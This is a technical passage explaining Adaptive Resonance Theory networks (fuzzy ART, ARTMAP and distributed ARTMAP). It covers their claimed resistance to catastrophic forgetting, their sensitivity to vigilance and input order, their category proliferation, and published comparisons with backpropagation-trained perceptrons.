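The theorem applies to the weights and does not guarantee that an input will keep the same category. In their proof of one-pass learning, Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that "some inputs may select different categories on future trials". For very small $\alpha$, this can only happen where boxes overlap, because the network assigns an input that lies in just one box to that box. New categories always start outside the existing boxes but can grow into them, as box 2 did. Such changes should therefore be rare when the tasks' inputs lie far apart, but may be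 common when the inputs are similar.

This limit matters for claims that ART is free of forgetting, such as the statement in *Deep ARTMAP* (2025) that ART algorithms are "typically immune to catastrophic forgetting". Brito da Silva and colleagues define stability by two conditions: a template never returns to a value it has left, and an endless stream of inputs produces only a finite number of categories. A network can meet both conditions and still assign an old input to a different category. In the worked example, the weights of category 1 would show no forgetting, but retesting the three inputs it had accepted would show that one had changed category.

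The guarantee of one-pass learning also depends on the choice parameter, $\alpha$. In 1999, Georgiopoulos and colleagues noted that no one had proved that training on a repeated list would end for every value of $\alpha$. They proved that it ends for a variant with a very large $\alpha$, in which the largest box stops changing after the first pass through the list, the second largest after the second pass, and so on.

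Because boxes never shrink, mistakes are also permanent, and with fast learning a single noisy input can stretch a box all the way to include it. As a partial remedy, Carpenter and colleagues let a new category copy its first input at once but then make it learn more slowly. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, one stray input stretches the box only a tenth of the way, and it takes more such inputs to stretch it further.

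This remedy weakens the protection for old members. An input may remain outside the box that accepted it, and it can fail the match test if the box later grows in another direction. In the network with a vigilance of 0.75, suppose a category at 0.4 accepts an input at 0.6 and, with a $\beta$ of 0.1, stretches only to 0.42. If many inputs then arrive at 0.2, the box grows to cover roughly 0.2 to 0.42. Including 0.6 would now require a size of about 0.4, so the category rejects it.

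Some kinds of learning should overwrite earlier learning. Grossberg argued in 2013 that it is useful for the brain to forget the motor settings that suited an infant's body. He proposed that the brain learns movements by a different mechanism from the one ART describes.

### How vigilance changes the categories

According to *Adaptive Resonance Theory (ART)*, the guide to the AdaptiveResonanceLib software library, all inputs merge into one category at a vigilance of 0, and every distinct input gets its own category at 1. Between these extremes, a small change in vigilance can regroup the same data. The next table shows how the five inputs from the worked example are grouped on a first pass in the same order.

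| Vigilance | Maximum box size | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | All five inputs together |
| 0.69 | 0.62 | (0, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.5); (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) |
| 0.72 | 0.56 | (0, 0.4) alone; the other four together |
| 0.82 | 0.36 | (0, 0.4) alone; (0.3, 0.3) alone; the other three together |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | Each input alone |

Raising the vigilance from 0.69 to 0.72 still produces two categories but changes which inputs belong to each. The second input no longer fits in the first input's category, so it starts a new category, which all later inputs join.

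If vigilance is low, an old category can absorb inputs from a new task. The network then can no longer distinguish the old material from the new, even though the category's weights remain stable in the sense of the theorem. High vigilance keeps the two apart but requires more categories, each covering a narrower range of inputs, and at a vigilance of 1 the network becomes a lookup table.

Even at low vigilance, the original algorithm can create more categories than the match test requires, because an unused unit also competes. With starting weights of 1, the unused unit scores about 0.5. Any category that could pass the match test scores at least about $\rho$, so the unused unit never beats an acceptable category at a vigilance above 0.5, but it sometimes can at a lower vigilance. For example, suppose the vigilance is 0 and the only category is a point at 0 on a single feature. An input at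 0.9 gives that category a score of 0.1, so the unused unit wins even though the old category would have passed the match test. Starting the weights well above 1 can prevent this.

In a simulation with a vigilance of 0.4, Carpenter and colleagues fed a network random points from a square. The network formed eight overlapping boxes that covered the whole square, after which no input could change the network. It would have needed a higher vigilance to form new categories for a later task with inputs from the same square.

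Unsupervised data don't indicate the right vigilance setting. Brito da Silva and colleagues observe that ART users don't have to choose the number of categories but must choose the vigilance instead, which is also difficult. Feedback can help when it is available: Carpenter and Grossberg proposed that a wrong answer should raise the vigilance, so that the network searches for a narrower category. ARTMAP, the supervised form of ART, uses this idea.

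### How the order of inputs changes the categories

If the five inputs arrive in reverse order, again with a vigilance of 0.69, then (0.3, 0.7), (0.3, 0.3), (0.3, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6) all join the first category, whose box reaches a size of 0.5. Including (0, 0.4) would stretch the box to 0.8, so that input starts a second category. In the original order, (0, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) shared a category. Both arrangements are stable, so repeating the inputs will not change one into the other.

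The order of inputs can also change the number of categories. With one feature and a vigilance of 0.65, a category's box can be at most 0.35 wide. If inputs arrive in the order 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, they form two categories, one covering 0 to 0.3 and the other 0.6 to 0.9. If 0.3 and 0.6 arrive first, they share a category, and extending it to either 0 or 0.9 would make it 0.6 wide. Those two inputs therefore each form their own category, and the network ends up with three.

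The rule that protects old categories also causes this dependence. Early inputs determine where the boxes start, and later inputs can enlarge a box but cannot move or divide it. Fuzzy ART therefore keeps early groupings even if later data show that different ones would have been better, whereas an MLP trained on one task after another tends to favour the most recent material.

Brito da Silva and colleagues list order dependence as an open problem for ART and for incremental clustering methods in general. It is worst when a network learns quickly from a stream of inputs. It also appears in experiments that resemble sequential tasks. In *Incremental cluster validity index-guided online learning for performance and robustness* (2021), ART-based networks received groups of data one after another, and their categories for the first two groups were much smaller than those for the last five.

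The AdaptiveResonanceLib guide recommends shuffling the training data to avoid a systematic bias from the order of collection, although different shuffles can still produce different categories. Shuffling requires all the data at once, and with all the data available, an MLP could also largely avoid interference by training on the tasks together. Other remedies sort the inputs before training, or merge, split and delete categories afterwards. Each of these either needs stored data or gives up part of the rule that old categories only grow.

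Qu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Initialization-Agnostic Clustering with Iterative Adaptive Resonance Theory*, deal with poor vigilance settings by running fuzzy ART repeatedly over the same dataset and removing unreliable categories. Between passes, some inputs move to another category with an overlapping region, much as (0.3, 0.5) did. The method treats any category that has lost members as unreliable and deletes it, then lowers the vigilance of the remaining categories by 1% so that they can take in the leftover inputs. In tests on 15 datasets, this made the results less sensitive to the initial vigilance.

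Qu and colleagues designed the method for a fixed dataset. If the data switched to a new task between passes, a category from the first task would lose all its members because its inputs had stopped arriving, and the method would delete it.

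## How has ART performed against backpropagation-trained perceptrons?

Fuzzy ART sorts inputs into categories but does not label them, so it cannot replace an MLP classifier by itself. ARTMAP links each category to a label and treats a wrong prediction as a sign that the category is too broad. ART's developers have long argued that their networks avoid catastrophic forgetting and that networks trained with backpropagation cannot. But their supporting comparisons mostly measure accuracy and training speed on mixed data, which does not test whether either kind of network retains a task after training on it stops.

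### How ARTMAP learns labels

Carpenter, Grossberg and Reynolds (1991) built ARTMAP from two ART modules. One sorts the inputs, such as descriptions of mushrooms, and the other sorts the correct answers, such as "edible" and "poisonous". A layer between them, the map field, links each input category to its predicted answer. When there are only a few fixed labels, the second module doesn't need to learn categories, and ARTMAP amounts to a single ART network whose categories each carry one permanent label.

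Labels help set the vigilance parameter, which users of unsupervised ART have to guess. Grossberg (2020), in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, describes a simulation in which ART 1 sorted the first 20 letters of the alphabet into four categories at a vigilance of 0.5 and into nine at 0.8. If the network also has to name the letters, it will sooner or later make a mistake when one category contains both C and D.

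ARTMAP responds to wrong answers with *match tracking*:

1. The vigilance starts at a baseline, often 0, and the category with the highest choice score predicts its label.
2. If the label is right, the category learns the input in the usual way.
3. If the label is wrong, the vigilance rises until it is just above the match between the input and that category, which therefore fails the match test.
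4. The search goes on at the higher vigilance until a category both passes the test and predicts the right label. If none does, the network creates a new category.
5. The vigilance drops back to the baseline before the next input.

In the version that Connolly, Granger and Sabourin (2008), in *Supervised Incremental Learning with the Fuzzy ARTMAP Neural Network*, used, the raised vigilance is

$$\rho = \frac{|I \wedge w_J|}{|I|} + \varepsilon$$

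with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.001. This is close to the smallest increase that will reject the wrong category, so categories stay as broad as the errors allow. Carpenter and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who has learned what bananas taste like and then bites into a green one. The surprise draws attention to colour, and the person forms a new category for green bananas without changing the general one.

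In the previous section, a few broad boxes covered a whole square, and no later input could change the network. Match tracking also removes this obstacle, because a wrong answer in ARTMAP raises the vigilance and a new category can then form inside an old box.

### A small sequence, worked through

Suppose a fuzzy ARTMAP network has one input feature, fast learning, a baseline vigilance of 0 and $\alpha = 0.001$. It learns two edible items and then two poisonous ones.

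| Input | Label | First category tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Edible | – | Founds category 1 (edible) |
| 0.5 | Edible | Category 1, correct | Box 1 grows to cover 0.2 to 0.5 |
| 0.4 | Poisonous | Category 1, wrong; vigilance rises to 0.701 | Founds category 2 (poisonous) |
| 0.6 | Poisonous | Category 1, wrong; vigilance rises to 0.601 | Category 2 passes with a match of 0.8, and its box grows to cover 0.4 to 0.6 |

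The third input lies inside box 1, and one presentation is enough to record it as an exception. A network trained by backpropagation would normally need many small steps to do this.

The network now answers "poisonous" for 0.5, which it had learned as edible, because the smaller of the two overlapping boxes wins, as in the fuzzy ART example. It has lost one of its two old answers, although category 1 is unchanged.

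If 0.5 were presented again with its correct label, the network would correct the mistake. Category 2 would predict wrongly, the vigilance would rise to 0.801, and category 1, with a match of 0.7, would fail as well. The network would then create a third category for 0.5 alone. This correction adds another category and requires presenting the old item again, which sequential training does not allow.

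Contradictory labels are harder still. If the input 0.4 has its own category, labelled "edible", and then appears again labelled "poisonous", the network creates a second category with the same template under Connolly and colleagues' rule. The two categories tie for every input until later learning changes one of them, so an arbitrary tie-break decides which label the network gives. ARTMAP needs some extra input, like the list markers in McCloskey and Cohen's version of the word-pair experiment, to distinguish tasks that label the same input differently.

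### Grossberg's case against backpropagation

In 1988 Grossberg published a list of 17 differences between ART and backpropagation, and in 2020 he repeated it as a critique of deep learning. According to Grossberg, ART learns in real time and can do so without labels, while backpropagation learns offline. He writes that ART stabilises its own learning for any number of inputs, whereas backpropagation suffers catastrophic forgetting. ART can also keep learning forever, but someone has to switch off learning in a backpropagation network once the database gets too large. Finally, ART goes directly to the best-matching category instead of getting stuck in a local minimum, a solution that no small change can improve. Grossberg concludes that ART overcomes all 17 problems.

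He calls the attempts to repair backpropagation "epicycles", after the extra circles astronomers added to Ptolemy's model of the solar system to make it fit observations. His main example is EWC. He objects that it needs an outside observer with access to many training examples at once to estimate which weights matter, and that it does this calculation offline with quantities that are not available at each connection. He grants that such methods may reduce forgetting but thinks they don't remove its cause.

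Carpenter and Grossberg (1993) warn in *A Neural Network Architecture for Autonomous Learning, Recognition, and Prediction* that when a feedforward network trained by correcting its errors learns new faces, it could lose its memory of a parent's face. ARTMAP, by contrast, can keep learning until it runs out of units, and its designer can supply as many units as necessary.

Several of the 17 differences concern how the networks work and can be settled without a benchmark. ART's weight changes use only local quantities, unlike backpropagation's. This matters for modelling the brain, but a network can learn locally and still forget, as plain competitive learning does. Other items on the list are out of date. For example, large language models now learn by backpropagation from unlabelled text.

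The claims about memory are partly right, since sequential training makes MLPs forget and fuzzy ART's templates settle. But Grossberg also writes that an unpredictable part of a deep network's memory can collapse on any trial while it learns a large database. He cites experiments by McCloskey and Cohen and by Ratcliff, in which networks learned material in sequence. These don't show that a network trained on well-mixed data is prone to sudden collapse, and such networks routinely learn many tasks together. The item about best matches doesn't mean that ART's answers are correct. In the worked example, category 2 was the best match for 0.5 by ART's choice score but had the wrong label.

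Grossberg compares ARTMAP with a 2017 method by Velez and Clune that reduces forgetting by releasing simulated chemical signals in parts of a network, but the two were tested on quite different problems. Velez and Clune used a foraging task in which the food value of items could change with the seasons. Grossberg says ARTMAP solved a related problem when it learned to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones without catastrophic forgetting. The mushrooms never changed from edible to poisonous, though, and ARTMAP handles such changes badly without a cue for the season.

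The charge of epicycles could also be made against ART. Connolly and colleagues list a dozen versions of ARTMAP that researchers developed to improve its performance, including ART-EMAP, ARTMAP-IC, Gaussian ARTMAP, ellipsoid ARTMAP and boosted ARTMAP. But a long history of modifications is normal for a method in use, and is weak evidence about whether the core idea is sound.

### Accuracy and speed on fixed datasets

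The mushroom data that Grossberg refers to come from the 1991 paper. The dataset contains 8,124 hypothetical mushrooms based on a field guide's descriptions of 23 species, and about 52% of them are edible. Each has 22 features, such as odour and cap colour, which Carpenter and colleagues coded as 126 binary inputs. They trained ARTMAP on random samples of different sizes and tested it on the remaining mushrooms. It nearly always reached 100% accuracy on the training sample within one or two passes. The figures below are averages over ten runs, with the range for the number of categories.

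| Training examples | Wrong, baseline vigilance 0 | Categories | Wrong, baseline vigilance 0.7 | No answer | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12.4% | 4–6 | 0.9% | 36.8% | 14–18 |
| 125 | 4.4% | 5–14 | 0.7% | 16.1% | 33–37 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 7–18 | 0.04% | 0.5% | 53–66 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 11–22 | 0% | 0.02% | 61–73 |

With a baseline of 0, the network always returns a guess, but with a baseline of 0.7 it can return "I don't know" when a mushroom matches no category closely enough. This option is useful because a wrong guess could lead someone to eat a poisonous mushroom.

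These are excellent results for so few categories. In another set of runs, the network saw mushrooms one at a time, predicted each label and then learned from it. It made no errors in the last 1,300 of 8,100 trials. But Carpenter and colleagues compared the network with two symbolic machine-learning systems rather than an MLP. STAGGER reached 95% accuracy after 1,000 examples, and HILLARY did about as well.

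The test also could not detect forgetting, because edible and poisonous mushrooms of every species arrived in random order throughout. A sequential test could have used the same data, for example by training the network on the 11 *Agaricus* species, then on the 12 *Lepiota* species, and then testing it on the *Agaricus* species again.

Fuzzy ARTMAP is the version of ARTMAP for graded inputs. In 1992 its developers compared it with published results for backpropagation and for a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate rules by selection and recombination. They tested it on four problems: deciding whether a point lies inside a circle drawn in a square, telling two intertwined spirals apart, approximating a curve, and recognising printed letters from numerical descriptions. The largest reported difference in speed was on a benchmark that took fuzzy ARTMAP five passes through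 the data and backpropagation 20,000.

Carpenter, Grossberg and Iizuka (1992), in *Comparative Performance Measures of Fuzzy ARTMAP, Learned Vector Quantization, and Back Propagation*, again found that fuzzy ARTMAP needed far fewer passes than backpropagation to reach a fixed standard, this time on handwritten characters. The highest recognition rates came from voting, in which several fuzzy ARTMAP networks learn the same data in different orders and the majority decides. Voting helps because ART is sensitive to order, so these networks tend to make different mistakes. But it requires keeping the data and reshuffling them, so a network that trains on each task only once cannot use it in this form.

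Comparisons by other researchers gave mixed results. On a satellite image of Vienna, fuzzy ARTMAP classified land use with very close to the maximum possible accuracy, while a multilayer perceptron had trouble distinguishing some of the classes. On handwritten characters, however, later researchers reported that fuzzy ARTMAP could not compete with some other well-known classifiers.

Fuzzy ARTMAP was therefore competitive with other classifiers in the early 1990s and learned unusually quickly, which matters for a system that sees each example only once. But fast learning doesn't guarantee retention, and these datasets didn't test retention because they were all fixed. A network could score 100% on any of them and still forget everything it had learned as soon as it began a second task.

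### What happens without the match test

A simulation that removes ART's match test gives better evidence about forgetting. Grossberg describes running it with Carpenter in 1987, using ART 1 and four binary patterns presented repeatedly in the order A, B, C, A, D. Pattern A contains every active feature of each of the other three. Without the templates that it matches against its inputs, ART 1 becomes an ordinary competitive network. For as long as the sequence repeated, it put A in category 1 the first time A appeared in each round and in category 2 the second time. With matching restored, A settled in one category.

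This experiment is properly controlled because the two networks differ only in the mechanism under test, and Carpenter and Grossberg showed that infinitely many such sequences exist. It establishes that matching stabilises competitive learning. However, the comparison does not involve backpropagation, and because the four patterns keep recurring, it does not test how well a network remembers a task after a long absence.

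### Learning one block at a time

By 2008, researchers had been citing fuzzy ARTMAP's ability to learn incrementally for well over a decade, but Connolly and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had assessed it. They tested it on five artificial problems, each with two classes and two input features. The network learned from 10,000 points, either all at once or in blocks of 100 or 1,000. It trained on each block until it stopped improving and did not train on that block again.

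The next table gives the results for a problem in which the two classes overlap so much that even the best possible classifier would misclassify 13% of the points. The category counts are approximate, calculated from the average number of training points per category.

| Training | Error on test points | Categories | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 points together | Lowest | 1,000 | 5.0 |
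| 10 blocks of 1,000 | 27.6% | 330 | 1.8 |
| 100 blocks of 100 | 29.3% | 250 | 1.0 |

Learning in blocks gave significantly more errors than learning from all the data, although the difference between the two block sizes was not significant. The error also tended to rise as the network learned more blocks, even though every block came from the same source and so should have helped or at least done no harm. Connolly and colleagues interpret this as overtraining, in which a network fits chance features of its training data.

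The worked example suggests how this can happen. Where classes overlap, an edible item often lies among poisonous ones. Match tracking gives it its own category, whose box can grow to cover points that the network previously classified correctly. With all the data available, the network can return to those points and add categories to correct the errors. This explanation fits the category counts, but Connolly and colleagues did not test it directly.

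On problems where the classes do not overlap, such as the circle in the square, the error fell as training went on. It reached about 4.5% with either block size, again higher than with all the data together.

The comparison is not quite equal, because the network that trained on everything made about five passes and ended up with three or four times as many categories. Some of its advantage may come from its size. The experiment still shows that a fuzzy ARTMAP network can lose accuracy when it learns from separate blocks, even though each template only changes in one direction.

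The experiment by Connolly and colleagues is also a mild test of incremental learning. They cite four requirements: a system should learn from new data, work without the old data, keep what it has learned and accept new classes. But every block contained equal numbers from both classes, so the network never had to learn a new class or remember one that had disappeared. They also didn't train an MLP on the same blocks. An MLP would probably have performed fairly well, because each block is a small sample of the whole problem.

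### One pass through four image datasets

Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026). They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Before attacking their networks, they trained fuzzy ARTMAP on the raw pixels of ordinary images, showing it each image once. The next table gives the results at a vigilance of 0.9.

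| Dataset | Training images | Categories | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 7,291 | 6,000 | 92.3% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 56,000 | 94.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 60,000 | 57,000 | 80.7% |
| EMNIST-Letters (handwritten letters) | 124,800 | 114,000 | 80.8% |

An accuracy of 94.9% on MNIST is respectable for one pass with no stored images to replay. Cairns and colleagues did not report an MLP's accuracy for comparison, but even a small MLP commonly reaches about 98% after several passes through shuffled images.

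On MNIST, the network created 56,000 categories for 60,000 images, so nearly every image got its own category. This happened because vigilance limits the size of each category's box. With 784 pixels and a vigilance of 0.9, a box can have a total size of at most 784 × 0.1 = 78.4. Two images can share a category only if the differences between their pixels add up to no more than that, and two handwritten 3s often differ by more because one is thicker or sits slightly further to the left.

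Each category has 1,568 weights, two for every pixel, so the 56,000 categories hold about 88 million numbers, more than the 47 million in the training images. At this setting, the network works much like a lookup table that returns the label of the most similar stored image.

A lower vigilance would probably produce fewer categories. Cairns and colleagues tried settings down to 0 and chose 0.9 because it gave the best overall resistance to attack. The lowest settings gave poor accuracy, so there is a trade-off between memory and accuracy. The handful of categories that sufficed for the mushrooms is a poor guide to that trade-off, because mushrooms described by 22 well-chosen features are much easier to group than images described by their pixels.

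These numbers also weaken the old comparisons of training speed, which counted passes through the data. That measure favours ART when each pass takes little computation, but fuzzy ARTMAP compares every input with every category. On MNIST, this takes roughly 44 million operations per image, averaged over a pass in which the number of categories grows from zero to 56,000. Backpropagation in an MLP with 100 hidden units takes roughly 240,000 operations per image. By this count, fuzzy ARTMAP's single pass requires as much arithmetic as well over a hundred passes for the MLP.

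Grossberg's claim that ARTMAP can explain its answers has the same problem. Each category translates into a rule, such as "if the mushroom has these five features, it is poisonous". A person can read a dozen such rules, but a list of 56,000 rules about 784 pixels each explains very little. Even a short list depends on the training examples. Two networks trained on different sets of 125 mushroom examples both scored about 96%, but one used nine categories and the other four.

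### A second round of training

One part of the study by Cairns and colleagues comes close to testing retention, though they designed it for another purpose. In their offline version of adversarial training, a network first learns all the ordinary images, then learns altered versions of them with the correct labels. They then test the network on ordinary images again.

Networks that went through this second round scored 94.5% on MNIST, against 94.9% for networks that stopped after the first. The corresponding scores were 81.4% against 80.8% on EMNIST-Letters, and 82.2% against 80.7% on Fashion-MNIST. There was practically no forgetting, even though the networks never returned to the ordinary images. However, the second round increased memory use, with the number of categories on MNIST rising from 56,000 to 103,000.

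The second round was closely related to the first, which made retention easier. An altered picture of a 3 is still a 3, so the new images supported the old answers. New classes, or old images with new labels, would have been a much harder test. This comparison also did not include an MLP.

In a related experiment on the USPS digits, the second round of training used only the altered images that the networks had misclassified. Before this round, the winning category's match was usually slightly higher for ordinary images than for altered ones, with averages of 0.997 and 0.987. Afterwards the order reversed, with averages of 0.968 and 0.983. Rejecting images with a low match would have gone from moderately useful to worse than chance. ARTMAP's "I don't know" output depends on this match value, so a threshold that works after one round of training may fail after the next, even if accuracy on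 the old images does not fall.

Cairns and colleagues also found that categories with different labels had moved closer together. By their measure, the smallest separation between such categories fell by 78%, while the number of categories nearly doubled. Accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at about 92%, so the crowding did no visible harm there. However, the small network in the worked example lost an old answer when its categories were crowded in this way.

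### A jammed brake drum

A network that keeps learning suits robotics, because a robot may meet a situation that wasn't in its training data. In *Continuous learning of contact episodes from proprioceptive sensors in industrial assembly scenarios*, Bargsten, Rakovitis and colleagues used ART to monitor a robot arm that lowers a brake drum onto a wheel hub. The fit is tight, and the drum sometimes jams. Their program measures the force at the end of the arm, calculates how quickly it changes and breaks the signal down into frequencies up to about 30 Hz, which are the network's input.

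The network is a variant called distributed dual vigilance fuzzy ART, in which every category is itself a small fuzzy ART network. A category can therefore use a group of small boxes to cover an irregular region that one large box would fit badly. In a run of about ten lifting and lowering movements, the drum jammed once, 204 seconds in. The signal matched none of the network's categories, so it created a new one. The robot's control program could use the appearance of a new category as a warning to stop and try again.

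The demonstration shows that ART can flag something unfamiliar while running, which is useful in a factory, but it provides very little evidence about forgetting. It contains a single jam, which Bargsten and colleagues acknowledge is plainly visible in the signal. They give no accuracy figure for the task and no comparison with an MLP, and they did not check whether the network still recognised earlier kinds of contact after learning many new ones. They also chose the vigilance and other settings by a search beforehand, so the system needed some preparation before it could learn on its own.

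### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies trains ARTMAP and an MLP on the same sequence of tasks and then retests both on the early ones. The controlled experiments on ART used four binary patterns, with and without the match test, and a set of two-class problems with two input features, on which learning in blocks did worse than learning from all the data. The image experiments are thousands of times larger, but they change the training material only once, and only mildly.

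In a direct comparison on split MNIST, fuzzy ARTMAP would probably retain much more than an ordinary MLP. The MLP would score about 20% in the class-incremental setting. Fuzzy ARTMAP should stay fairly close to its usual 95%, because at a vigilance of 0.9 it would give almost every image its own category, whatever the order of the tasks.

But an MLP that kept all 60,000 images and retrained on them would also avoid most of the forgetting, with only about half as much storage as fuzzy ARTMAP. A more informative test would give both networks the same limited memory. A fuzzy ARTMAP category takes as many numbers as two stored images, so a network with 500 categories should be compared with an MLP that can replay 1,000 images. With 500 categories for 60,000 images, fuzzy ARTMAP would have to group an average of about 120 images into each category, and its boxes would have to be much larger than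 they were at a vigilance of 0.9.

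## What does a single-winner code cost, and can ART use distributed codes?

Fuzzy ARTMAP created 56,000 categories for 60,000 MNIST images, an extreme case of category proliferation. High vigilance caused it in that case by keeping every box small. But categories also multiply at a vigilance of 0 when classes overlap or some labels are wrong. Because only one category determines the output for each input, the network often has to create a separate category to record an exception.

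### How wrong labels multiply categories

In the previous section's example, the network's "poisonous" category, built from items at 0.4 and 0.6, also covered an edible item at 0.5. Correcting that error would have taken a third category. If the two "poisonous" labels had been mistakes, a single edible category could have held all the items. Noise therefore uses extra memory both for the bad examples and for the good examples that they disrupt.

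The shape of the categories adds to the problem. Anagnostopoulos and Georgiopoulos (2000) point out that a box describes its members by their range on each feature, which is often a poor summary of how data, especially noisy data, are spread. To fill a circle, for example, the network needs one large box and many small ones around the edge. Boxes near the edge also cover points outside the circle, and those points then need boxes of their own.

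Parrado-Hernández, Gómez-Sánchez and Dimitriadis (2003), in *Study of distributed learning as a solution to category proliferation*, measured both effects. They trained fuzzy ARTMAP on 2,000 points from a square of side 1 to predict which of four circles, if any, each point lay in. It used 53 categories on average and classified 88% of new points correctly. They then shifted the training points at random, with a standard deviation of 0.05, but kept the original labels, so points that crossed the edge of a circle were now mislabeled. The number of categories rose to 146, and accuracy fell to 77%.

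With four squares instead of circles, the number of categories rose from 32 to 176 and accuracy fell from 96% to 73%. Boxes fit squares almost perfectly until noise blurs the edges. In a harder test, the network created 4,134 categories to approximate a curved surface from 5,000 noisy points.

### What a distributed code saves

The designer fixes an MLP's size in advance, so it does not depend on how noisy the data are. A hidden unit with two inputs switches on gradually across a line, and ten such lines can enclose a circle fairly closely, so the network can be as small as ten hidden units with 41 adjustable parameters in total. On a similar problem with one circle, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues found that fuzzy ARTMAP needed 23 categories, which have 92 weights.

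The MLP also tolerates wrong labels better, because many examples adjust the same weights. If 10% of the labels in some region are wrong, training on squared error moves the output there toward 0.9 instead of 1, which still gives the right answer. This averaging depends on small steps and mixed data, and a large MLP can still memorise wrong labels if it trains for long enough.

In 1994 Gail Carpenter began to publish a series of attempts to combine ART with the MLP. Carpenter (1996), in *Distributed learning, recognition, and prediction by ART and ARTMAP neural networks*, aimed to keep ART's fast, stable learning while gaining the MLP's compression and noise tolerance. ART's existing learning rule fails badly with the obvious approach, in which several categories respond to each input and all learn from it. Carpenter (1999), in *Combining distributed and localist computations in real-time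 neural networks*, notes that unless learning is very slow, the weights of every active unit would converge to the same input, so a barely active unit would lose its old category as completely as the winner.

### Three ways to send a signal

Carpenter's solution changes how a connection transmits a signal. In almost all neural networks, the signal is the sending unit's activity multiplied by a weight. *Spatial Pattern Learning, Catastophic Forgetting and Optimal Rules of Synaptic Transmission* compares this *product rule* with a *capacity rule* and a *threshold rule* in a network called the distributed outstar. An outstar is a unit that learns to reproduce a pattern across a layer of target units, much as an ART category sends its template back to the input layer. The distributed outstar replaces that single unit with a layer of units.

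For a unit with activity $y$ and a connection with weight $w$, the threshold rule sends

$$\max(0,\; y - \tau), \qquad \tau = 1 - w$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. A unit that wins outright has an activity of 1, so it sends $1 - (1 - w) = w$, exactly as it would under the product rule. A losing unit has an activity of 0 and sends nothing under either rule. The capacity rule also gives these results, so nobody using a winner-take-all network could tell the three apart.

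They differ when activity lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a unit has an activity of 0.3 and a connection with a weight of 0.2:

- The product rule sends 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.
- The threshold rule sends max(0, 0.3 − 0.8) = 0.
- The capacity rule sends 0.2, if the weight simply caps the signal, as the name suggests.

This matters because the outstar's weights shrink when the total signal reaching a target unit exceeds that unit's activity, which Carpenter calls "atrophy due to disuse". If the current input lacks the target's feature, the target's activity is 0, and learning continues until the total signal reaching it is also 0. Under the product rule, any active unit keeps sending a signal until its weight reaches 0, so the weight of 0.2 falls to 0. Under the threshold rule, the connection already sends no signal, so its weight stays at 0.2.

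A larger weight can still change under the threshold rule, but only by a limited amount. With an activity of 0.3, a weight of 0.9 sends a signal of 0.2 and can fall to 0.7, where the signal is 0 and learning stops. A unit with activity $y$ can never lower a weight below $1 - y$. This limit holds however many times the input recurs, unlike the protection from a low learning rate.

### Dividing the learning among active units

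In distributed ART, the activities of all the category units add up to 1. With fast learning, if the total signal to a target is too large, every contributing signal shrinks by the same proportion until the total is right. Suppose three units have activities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each has a weight of 0.8 to a feature whose value in the current input is 0.2. The threshold of each connection is 0.2, and each unit sends only the amount by which its activity exceeds the threshold, so the signals are 0.4, 0.1 and 0. Their total is 0.5, so each signal has to fall by 60% to bring the total down to 0.2.

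| Activity | Weight before | Weight after, distributed ART | Weight after, older rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The weights change by 0.30 in total, compared with 1.80 under the older rule. If the first unit had won outright, only its weight would have changed, falling from 0.8 to 0.2, as in fuzzy ART. Carpenter proved that, whether one unit is active or many, one input can never change the weights leading to a feature by more than 1 minus the feature's value, which is also the limit in fuzzy ART.

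The connections from the input to the category units follow a related rule. A threshold there rises only if the unit's activity exceeds the sum of the threshold and the input value:

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \tau + \beta\,\max(0,\; y - \tau - I)$$

where $I$ is the input value and $\beta$ the learning rate. In terms of boxes, a unit's box expands temporarily as its activity falls. A weakly active unit often has a box so large that it already contains the input, and then it has nothing to learn.

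The designer also has to decide how strongly the units compete. In one of Carpenter's rules, each unit's activity is proportional to its score raised to a power $p$, so a higher $p$ gives the highest-scoring units a larger share of the activity. Carpenter gives an example with two units whose scores are 3.20 and 2.82. With $p = 1$, their activities are 0.53 and 0.47, and the input raises one of the second unit's thresholds by 0.068. With $p = 5$, the activities are 0.65 and 0.35, and no thresholds change. Under winner-take-all competition, the first unit would have an activity of 1 and one of its thresholds would rise by 0.30. Spreading the code reduced learning in this example, but learning did not decrease steadily as the code became more spread out. Carpenter acknowledges that users will usually need to compare several rules for each application.

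Thresholds can only rise, so they eventually settle, as the weights do in fuzzy ART. Later learning can still change the answer to an old input, as it can in fuzzy ART. Here it does so by changing the other units' scores, which can change the mixture of units that responds.

### Distributed ARTMAP

Carpenter, Milenova and Noeske (1998), in *Distributed ARTMAP*, added labels to this design. The network handles a training example as follows:

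1. Every category receives a score, and competition turns the scores into activities.
2. The categories vote for their labels. Each vote is the category's activity multiplied by the number of examples it has learned so far, a method called *instance counting*.
3. If the winning label is right and the combined templates match the input closely enough, the network switches off the categories that voted for other labels. The rest share the learning.
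4. If the label is wrong or the match is too poor, the network switches to a single winner and treats the example just as fuzzy ARTMAP would, including match tracking.

Distributed ARTMAP is a hybrid of distributed and single-winner codes. In *A Neuro-Fuzzy System that Uses Distributed Learning for Compact Rule Set Generation*, Parrado Hernandez, Gómez Sanchez and colleagues say it switches to a single winner because there is no good way to penalise a group of units for a wrong answer without destabilising what they have learned. A contradictory example can still create a new category. The savings come from examples the group already classifies correctly, because boxes no longer have to expand to cover every point.

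When its developers tested distributed ARTMAP on the circle-in-the-square task, it reduced the average number of categories from 16.7 to 11.7, while accuracy fell from 92% to 90.6%. That tradeoff is reasonable, but a reduction of five categories is small.

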